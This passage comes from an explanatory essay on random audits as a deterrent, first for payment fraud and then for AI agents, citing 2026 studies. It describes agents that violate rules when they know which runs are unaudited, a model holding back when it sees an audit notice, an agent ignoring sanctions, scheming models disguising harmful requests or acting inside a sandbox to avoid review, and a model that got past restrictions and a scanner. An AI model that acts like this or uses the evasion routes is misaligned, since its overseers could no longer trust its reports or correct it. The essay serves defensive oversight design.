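| Improper payment | Cheat loses $900; company loses $2 | Cheat gains $100; company loses $100 |
| Honest payment | Company loses $2 | Nothing lost |

If the company checks a share *p* of small payments, the cheat's expected gain per payment is

*100 × (1 − p) − 900 × p = 100 − 1,000p*

The average gain from cheating is $100 when the company never checks small payments, zero when it checks 10% of them, and negative above that. If it checks 11%, cheating loses $10 on average. With 1,000 small payments a day, checking 11% means 110 checks a day, which cost $220.

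Random checks also reverse the advantage of splitting a theft into steps. Someone who takes $1,000 in ten small payments has no chance of being caught under the known threshold, but a 69% chance if the company checks 11% of payments at random. Real checks sometimes miss problems, which lowers the odds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls and notices a fault 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20 = 32% in one audit and 69% over three audits.

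Checking too little may deter nobody. At a 9% checking rate, cheating still earns $10 per payment on average. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) similarly finds, in a more general model, that everyone misreports if the audit budget is too small. The square-root rule for screening could help divide checks among accounts of different risk, but it assumes that culprits don't react.

The company also has to keep checking even when it finds nothing. If it decided each day whether checks were worthwhile, it would stop whenever fewer than 2% of payments were improper, because a $2 check would then save less than $2 on average. Cheating would become worthwhile again, and the rates would settle at 10% of payments checked and 2% improper. Raising the penalty to $1,900 would halve the checks needed to 5% but still leave 2% of payments improper. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*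 (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties" in AI oversight. Software can avoid the problem by checking at a fixed rate instead of deciding each day whether to check.

The audit rate can be public, but nobody should be able to tell which actions will be checked. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) constructs an example in which a company audits 20% of an agent's runs and the agent knows which ones. The agent attempts a violation in 79.2% of runs, but the audit estimates a rate of zero. Auditing more runs wouldn't fix this error. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 mini followed a planted instruction to hold back when it saw an audit notice, but the paper doesn't show that models do this without being told to.

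One simple precaution is to wait until low-stakes actions have run before randomly choosing which ones to check, since someone can usually repair any damage. High-stakes actions need a check beforehand, but if the company checks all of them, it has no random choice to conceal from the agent.

Deterrence also works only on those who respond to the threat of being caught. An employee who could lose a job might respond, but an AI agent may not. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and went on offending. The agent had instructions to create conflict, so it treated the sanctions as more conflict. Even agents that respond at first may stop responding if they rarely see anyone caught, according to *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026).

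Random checks are still useful for agents that cannot be deterred, because the checks can reveal dangerous actions that the routing rule classed as minor. The company can then correct the rule.

### Agents that hide their aims

None of these defences can establish an agent's ultimate goal. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. A scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

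A long record of approved actions also doesn't settle whether an agent is scheming. If a scheming agent would behave exactly like an honest one until it had a good opportunity, 10,000 harmless actions before then would be equally likely from either, so they aren't evidence of honesty. A gate may still stop the harmful action, provided that the action looks harmful.

Trębacz and colleagues also recommend other kinds of monitoring, including reading the model's reasoning. After its long-running model worked around restrictions, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases with its new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor misbehaviour. However, the model that got past the scanner had openly explained what it was doing, so catching cases like that is weak evidence that the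 safeguards would catch an agent that conceals its plans.
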